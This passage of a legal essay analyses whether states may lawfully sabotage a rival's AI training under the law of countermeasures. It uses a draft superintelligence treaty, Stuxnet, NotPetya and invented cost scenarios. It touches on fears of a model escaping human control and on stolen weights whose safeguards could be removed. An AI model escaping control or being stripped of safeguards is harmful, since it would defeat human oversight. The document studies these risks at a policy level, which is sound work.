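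The treaty would also make it easier to hold B responsible for its companies' conduct. Each party must prohibit and prevent certain research by anyone in its jurisdiction, so B would be in breach if it let a private laboratory carry on such research. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains a similar duty. It describes many of its numerical limits as guesses, which would matter in assessing the gravity of a breach. B could admit exceeding a limit but argue that nobody had shown that doing so was dangerous.

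The injury would be easier to prove as well. Suppose that A obeys the treaty and leaves data centers idle at a cost of $20 billion a year, while B cheats for six months. A has paid $10 billion for restraint that B did not reciprocate. B could reply that A would have borne the same cost if B had complied, and that A still benefited from everyone else's restraint. A tribunal might therefore accept only part of the $10 billion. But A would already have suffered the loss and could prove it with its accounts, and none of the other possible breaches would cause A an injury of that size without an actual accident or attack.

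When one party breaks an arms control treaty, the others can usually suspend their own obligations, which here would mean that A resumed training too. That is the most obviously proportionate response, but if the treaty's premise is correct, it would add a second dangerous program to the first. A would have to look for a different obligation to suspend, such as a duty to release B's assets or supply B with equipment.

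Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its own rules for the response instead of leaving it to the general law. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. These actions may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

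Article XII thus departs from the rules on countermeasures at the points where they give A the most trouble. A party could act before any breach, and its action would have to be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". Proportionality would be measured against what it takes to stop the program, not against the injury suffered. States may agree to this among themselves because Article 55 of the ILC Articles allows special rules to displace the general ones. If B signed such a treaty and A later disabled one of B's training runs, A could rely on B's agreement and would not have to show that the operation was commensurate with an injury.

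In exchange, the draft adds some safeguards that MAIM lacks. A party that takes a Protective Action must publicly state the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, though it may delay the statement for security reasons. It must minimize harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat has gone. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, which would prevent the exchange of reprisals that expected-loss claims encourage.

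The Council might struggle to judge its own leading members. The draft requires it to approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each block an inspection on their own territory. Each could still act on what its own intelligence agencies found, so the two states most likely to sabotage each other would still judge much of the evidence themselves.

Military strikes raise a more serious legal problem. The draft justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter (unrelated to the ILC's Article 51). But a group of states cannot turn computer research into an armed attack by declaring it one in a treaty. If a treaty conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails. The draft could rely on consent instead, since a state may allow foreign forces to act on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty offers a partial precedent,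 because its members accepted in advance that the Union may intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent would still be valid if the government objected at the time of the intervention.

Scher and colleagues also cite earlier operations as precedents, including Stuxnet, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These operations show that some governments will use force or sabotage to keep others from acquiring a dangerous technology. They are weak authority for the claim that doing so is lawful, because many states condemned the strikes and no government has publicly defended Stuxnet in legal terms.

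Article XII is legally weakest where it applies to states outside the treaty. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that stayed out would not have breached it by training a large model, and would not have consented to sabotage. The drafters had good reason to include such states, since a single uncontrolled program anywhere could defeat the treaty's purpose. But to justify an operation against one of them as a countermeasure, A would still have to prove that the state had breached a customary duty, such as the duty of care.

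## The effects of sabotage set against the injury

Once State A can identify a breach and an injury, it has to estimate what its own operation would do to State B. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice wrote that "the effects of a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury suffered". Article 51 omits the word "effects", but the International Law Commission explains that the rule governs a countermeasure's "degree of intensity" as well as the choice of measure. A tribunal therefore still has to consider the measure's effects.

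A's good intentions do little to excuse an operation that causes too much damage. If A meant to slow one training run and instead shut down a payment network, a tribunal would weigh the shutdown. Even a modest operation can be unlawful if A's motive is bad. Schmitt and Johnson (2021) conclude in *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* that a response is unlawful if its main motive is revenge or punishment, or if it is unlikely to make the other state stop or make amends.

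A has to forecast the effects of the sabotage before it acts, and the forecast may be wrong. In the Chatham House study *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, Dias (2024) holds the injured state responsible for the consequences of a disproportionate measure, but adds that a court should take account of that state's circumstances when it acted. This presumably gives some protection to a state whose careful estimate proved wrong, but none to a state that made no estimate.

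### What A has to count

Damage to equipment is the easiest loss to price and the greatest threat to A's defence. According to Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, a cyber operation is a use of force if it does more than trivial damage to objects. Schmitt and Johnson report that the United States, Britain, Australia, France, the Netherlands and Finland have all rejected forcible countermeasures in cyberspace. If A's code burned out $200 million worth of chips, A would therefore lose the countermeasures defence, however large its own injury. The Dutch government also thinks that an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" might count as force, so a very costly operation could fall outside the defence even if it destroyed no equipment.

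B would usually lose mostly computing time and suffer delay. In *Countermeasures*, its commentary on the relevant chapter, the ILC accepts that a state cannot always undo everything a countermeasure does. Its example is a duty to give notice of an activity, because notice is useless once the activity has taken place. Similarly, B can restart its training but cannot recover the lost months. The ILC also warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. A three-month delay probably does not, since almost any suspension delays the other side, but A still has to count it among the effects of the sabotage.

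A reasonable value for the delay is what B would probably have earned or saved in those months. B may want to add the value of the decisive lead it would have gained by finishing first, but that claim is as speculative as A's claim about a future disaster.

Ordinary users would lose services too. The machines that train a model may also write code for businesses or help hospitals sort scans. The ILC accepts that a lawful countermeasure may cause companies to lose business and even bankrupt some of them. It is less tolerant of harm to people's basic needs, and quotes a UN committee that distinguished pressure on a government from "the collateral infliction of suffering upon the most vulnerable groups". Dias points out that the rights to life and health increasingly depend on digital systems, although lawyers disagree about how far a state owes human rights duties to people abroad. If A's operation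 breached its duties to protect fundamental human rights, Article 50 would rule it out however large A's injury was.

A third state, C, may also suffer. The Corn Products tribunal held that a countermeasure may affect a third party's interests but cannot extinguish its rights. It found that American investors had rights of their own under the North American trade agreement, so Mexico could not remove those rights to pressure the United States. If C's banks rent computing power in B and lose business during an outage, a tribunal may count that loss even if A has breached no obligation to C.

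B would probably also claim a right to develop technology. No general treaty gives states such a right over AI. The closest model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In 1974 the UN General Assembly declared that every state has a right to benefit from advances in science and technology, but the declaration is not binding. B's better argument is that sovereignty leaves each state free to choose its own economic policy. A tribunal could not put a monetary value on that freedom, but after the Danube judgment it would not need to do so to assess proportionality.

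### What an interruption costs

AI companies rarely publish the cost of their largest training runs. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that models then in training cost about $1 billion, and he expected the figure to reach several billion within two years. As a rough illustration, renting 200,000 advanced chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $960 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

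Data centers cost far more. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a data center with a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $50 billion to $60 billion. About $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia for chips and related equipment. If a site costs $55 billion, the Nvidia equipment loses its value over five years, and everything else lasts for twenty, the owner loses about $8 billion a year, or $22 million a day, while the site stands idle. Three months of idleness would cost about $2 billion, not counting any claims from customers.

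Sabotaging a single training run may cost B much less. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the sabotage strategy published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers watch training closely and can return to the last good copy of a model. If B lost two days of a 100-day run that cost $1 billion, the loss would be about $20 million. Damage this small is easier to justify as proportionate, but it is unlikely to make B change course. MIRI expects most sabotage to slow a program without stopping it, and reports that players in tabletop exercises about the US-China race commonly sabotaged each other's projects while both sides kept advancing.

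A might therefore repeat the operation. Schmitt accepts that a state may answer one wrong with several countermeasures, none of which would be enough alone, but together they must be proportionate to the injury. Fifty operations costing $20 million each would have to be proportionate as a single $1 billion response.

The effects would also be hard to confine, because AI developers often share their computers with other users. A cloud company's customers may share the same buildings, where they depend on the same power supply, cooling and network links, and often on the same login software. The company may move work between sites overnight, and chips that train a model one week may answer customers' questions the next. In October 2025 an ordinary fault in Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia interrupted apps and websites around the world, including those of British banks. An attacker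 who disabled similar shared systems could expect similar disruption.

MIRI observes that sabotaging all AI hardware is difficult because different organizations operate different makes of it. A therefore needs a broader operation to stop the program, which would affect more bystanders. B's laboratory may also rent its computers in another country, and A has no countermeasures defence against that country unless that country has itself wronged A.

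### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Schmitt and Johnson write that the United States and Israel are said to have used Stuxnet against the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz between 2006 and 2010. Schmitt puts the damage at more than 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In a more cautious early assessment, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The model Iran used often broke down anyway, but not usually in such numbers, and they thought Stuxnet could explain the difference.

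The Stuxnet worm spread beyond Natanz. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) summarizes a study by the security company Symantec, which traced 12,000 infections to five organizations in Iran. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran, so up to two in five were in other countries.

Stuxnet did little on most of those computers except copy itself, because its makers had designed it to damage one particular kind of industrial equipment. This careful design evidently limited the damage much more than the spread, so counting infections overstates the harm. But the owners still had to find and remove the worm. If 40,000 owners outside Iran each spent $500 (an invented figure) doing so, they spent $20 million in total because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

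Schmitt notes that experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack. By his test it was at least a use of force, because it broke so many machines. A use of force cannot be a lawful countermeasure, so by that test Stuxnet would not have been one even if the worm had never left the plant.

The NotPetya malware of 2017 did much more harm to bystanders. Schmitt and Johnson describe it as a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread globally and caused billions of dollars in losses. Russia has denied responsibility. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at up to $300 million, and a former White House official put the worldwide total at about $10 billion. The malware even reached companies in Russia.

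No state has defended NotPetya as a countermeasure, and only the people who released it know how much of its spread they expected or wanted. It is therefore good evidence of how large an error could be, but not of how much damage a careful saboteur would cause. If a state had suffered a $300 million injury and released something like NotPetya in response, it would have done as much damage to one Danish company as it had suffered itself.

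Dias concludes that states using cyber countermeasures should take greater precautions than usual and think well ahead about what an operation might do, because the effects are hard to predict and malware can spread out of control. Schmitt asks for "due care", which may require a state to map the system it intends to disrupt. The care required depends partly on how serious the state's injury is and how much further damage a delay would allow, so he would accept a rougher estimate of the effects in an emergency.

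The two approaches could lead to different advice about an AI program. A government that fears a catastrophe can always say it has no time to map anything. Dias's approach is safer here, because the people who would suffer from a bad estimate have no part in making it. But to map B's networks, A may have to break into them beforehand, and B may discover the intrusion and treat it as a wrong in itself.

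### Lawful training that a rival fears

Three invented cases illustrate how a tribunal might compare these effects with an injury. In each, B runs its AI program at a gigawatt site that costs $22 million a day when idle, and A's operation damages no equipment and does not otherwise count as force. The tribunal can measure proportionality against the injury, as the ILC does, or against what is needed to induce compliance, as the United States preferred.

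In the first case, B is training a very large model. No treaty forbids this, and B supervises its laboratories as carefully as A supervises its own. A fears that the model will escape human control, so it halts the whole site for 30 days. The idle machines cost B $660 million. Customers in B and elsewhere lose another $140 million, so the effects total $800 million.

B has committed no breach, so A has suffered no injury and there is no breach whose gravity could be considered. B has infringed none of A's rights, while the operation infringes B's control over its own territory and its freedom to decide what research to pursue. Under the injury yardstick, the operation is unlawful, and so would be a single day's interruption costing $22 million. The inducement yardstick gives the same result, because A cannot induce B to comply with rules that B is already obeying. This is true whether or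 not A's fear is reasonable.

A could lawfully cause B a greater loss by refusing to sell it chips, if no trade agreement forbids this. A would need no defence even if B lost $2 billion as a result.

If the sabotage violated B's sovereignty, B has also suffered an injury of at least $660 million, which a court could assess from electricity bills and accounts.

### A theft of model weights

In the second case, B's intelligence service steals a model's weights from a company in A. A can prove the theft, and the tribunal accepts that it was a breach. The company loses $600 million in sales. The breach is fairly grave, because a state agency acted deliberately and can now remove the model's safeguards. A demands that B delete its copies and pay compensation, and B refuses.

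A then disables the servers that run the stolen model, about a fifth of the site, for ten days. B loses $44 million from idle machines and spends $16 million on repairs. Its customers lose $140 million, so the effects total $200 million. Under the injury yardstick, this is proportionate by a wide margin. B's own loss also carries less weight than usual because B had no right to run the stolen model. Its customers may not have known about the theft, so A cannot discount their losses in the same way.

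Uncertainty could change this result. Suppose A's engineers see a 1 in 10 chance that the disruption will spread through the site's shared systems and raise the total cost to $3 billion. The average cost is then $480 million, which is still less than A's injury. But one such operation in ten would do five times as much harm as the theft, mostly to people who had nothing to do with it. If A takes the kind of precaution that Dias recommends, it should find a way to confine the operation, or use a measure with more predictable effects, such as freezing $400 million of B's deposits, rather than rely on the average.

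Under the inducement yardstick, A would have to show that ten days without the model might persuade B to delete its copies and pay. This is plausible if B depends on the model, but less so if B can run another copy elsewhere. A tribunal might also ask, as the Archer Daniels tribunal did, whether a less harmful measure would have worked. If a freeze on deposits would have put the same pressure on B, A may lose under the inducement yardstick even though it wins under the injury yardstick. Schmitt, who measures proportionality against the injury, expressly allows a state to do more than the minimum needed to secure compliance.

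A could respond in kind by copying one of B's models. Schmitt and Johnson argue that in-kind responses are normally proportionate because they tend to cause similar harm. Copying would also reduce A's legal risk, because if a court later decided that stealing weights breaks no rule, A's own copying would probably have broken none either. But B would still have the stolen weights, and A's main concern may be what B does with them.

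Now suppose A gives up on brief disruption and disables the program permanently. It erases B's models, training data, and every backup it can find. B spends $9 billion rebuilding them and loses $6 billion in sales in the meantime. The effects total $15 billion, 25 times A's injury, and most of them fall on research that B did itself.

The injury yardstick clearly rules this out. The theft was grave enough to justify a response somewhat larger than $600 million, but hardly one of $15 billion. The operation also fails under the inducement yardstick, regardless of its size. A countermeasure puts pressure on a state because the state can end it by complying. Once A has destroyed the program, B cannot recover it by deleting the stolen weights. Destroying the program can therefore only punish B for refusing to comply, although the threat of doing so might have induced B to comply.

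A permanent effect does not always rule out a countermeasure. If A could find and erase only the stolen copies, B would lose them for good, but B had no right to keep them and was already obliged to erase them.

### A breach of a training cap

In the third case, A and B are parties to a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size. B secretly starts a run 100 times the limit. A has left data centers idle to obey the treaty, and a tribunal accepts that B's cheating cost A $2 billion. The breach is about as grave as one can be without bloodshed, because B deliberately broke the central rule of a treaty written to prevent a disaster.

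A demands that B stop the run and admit inspectors. B refuses. A then interrupts the run for 60 days and promises to end the interruption as soon as B complies. The run occupies three-fifths of the site, so the idle machines cost B about $790 million. Repairs and ordinary users' loss of services bring the effects to about $1 billion.

Measured against A's injury, the response is proportionate because it costs half as much. Even if the tribunal had accepted only $500 million of A's loss, the gravity of the breach could probably have justified the difference. The rights in question also support A's case. B gave up its right to this training run when it joined the treaty, so it cannot easily complain about the delay to the model. B still has the right to use the rest of the site for lawful work, and A has not interfered with that part.

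The inducement yardstick also supports A, provided that milder pressure would not have worked. B knows what it has to do to end the interruption and can do it at any time. This is the main difference from the second case, where the program was erased and B had nothing left to regain.

The two yardsticks give different results if B restarts the run after every interruption. Four interruptions would cost B about $4 billion. A's injury would also grow while B kept cheating, but perhaps more slowly than B's losses. Under the inducement yardstick, A could continue as long as B refused to comply and the pressure might still work. Under the injury yardstick, A would eventually have to stop or rely increasingly on the gravity of the breach to justify continuing.

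### How much weight survival can carry

A government that believed its survival was at stake might want more than 60 days. Suppose A wants to keep B's entire site, including the part that does lawful work, out of operation for two years. At $8 billion a year, the idle site would cost B $16 billion. If users lost another $4 billion, the effects would total $20 billion, ten times the injury the tribunal accepted.

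A's best argument is that $2 billion understates the seriousness of the breach. The tribunal in the 1978 air dispute considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and the ILC later wrote that a tribunal should consider "the importance of the issue of principle involved". A would argue that no principle could matter more to a state than its own survival, and that B accepted this when it signed a treaty describing such training as too dangerous to allow.

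This argument is stronger than the one from expected loss, because A does not have to prove how likely a catastrophe is and can rely on a judgement about danger that both states wrote into the treaty. A could also partly meet Judge Reuter's demand for probable effects by showing that other governments were preparing to abandon the treaty because B had broken it.

But the American measures in the 1978 case were only somewhat more costly than the French action, and the tribunal applied a looser test than Article 51. The award is good authority for a response that somewhat exceeds the measurable loss, but it gives little support to one ten times as large.

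B can also appeal to principles. Schmitt thinks that when a countermeasure interferes with another state's communications systems, the assessment should include the general principle that such systems ought to work across borders. B could say the same about a site that foreign banks and hospitals rely on, and a tribunal would then have important principles to weigh on both sides.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not say definitively whether a state would break the law by using them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. A might cite this to show that ordinary limits can give way in extreme cases, but the Court was discussing self-defence, not countermeasures.

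The more serious obstacle is the Danube judgment, in which Hungary kept its basic right to a fair share of the river despite breaking a major treaty. The International Court of Justice added that Hungary's consent to the joint project did not authorize "a unilateral diversion of this magnitude". B could similarly argue that its consent to a training cap did not authorize A to close the whole site.

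A could reasonably reply that Hungary's right rested on a long-standing rule about shared rivers, whereas no court has recognized a basic right to advanced AI. The Court was also comparing a river with a power project, and nobody in that case claimed that a state would cease to exist. A tribunal might give B's technological freedom less protection than Hungary's water if the treaty itself treated the technology as a mortal danger.

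This reply works better for the forbidden run than for the rest of the site. B has no treaty right to train above the cap, so a tribunal that took A's survival seriously could let A block that run for much longer than 60 days. The treaty does not prohibit the site's other computing, and the danger that makes the breach so grave does not come from processing a hospital's scans or a bank's records. If this distinction holds, the 1978 award and the Danube judgment are compatible. The importance of the principle can justify a longer interruption of what B had no right to do, but B keeps its basic rights over everything else. No tribunal has yet reconciled the two decisions in this way.

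A may be unable to stop the forbidden run without also stopping lawful work that shares its infrastructure. A would then have to show why a measure outside the data center, such as freezing B's assets, would not be enough. The harm to lawful users would count fully against the sabotage, even though B chose to run both at the same site.

A's conduct during the interruption would also matter. The award published by the United Nations describes how uncertainty about the parties' aims in 1978 produced "suspicion, concern and misjudged reactions" and made the dispute worse. B would have good reason to be suspicious if A used the two years to train a larger model of its own. If A stopped B's program citing its survival and then took the lead with the same technology, it would face much the same objection as Czechoslovakia, which had used most of the river for its own benefit.
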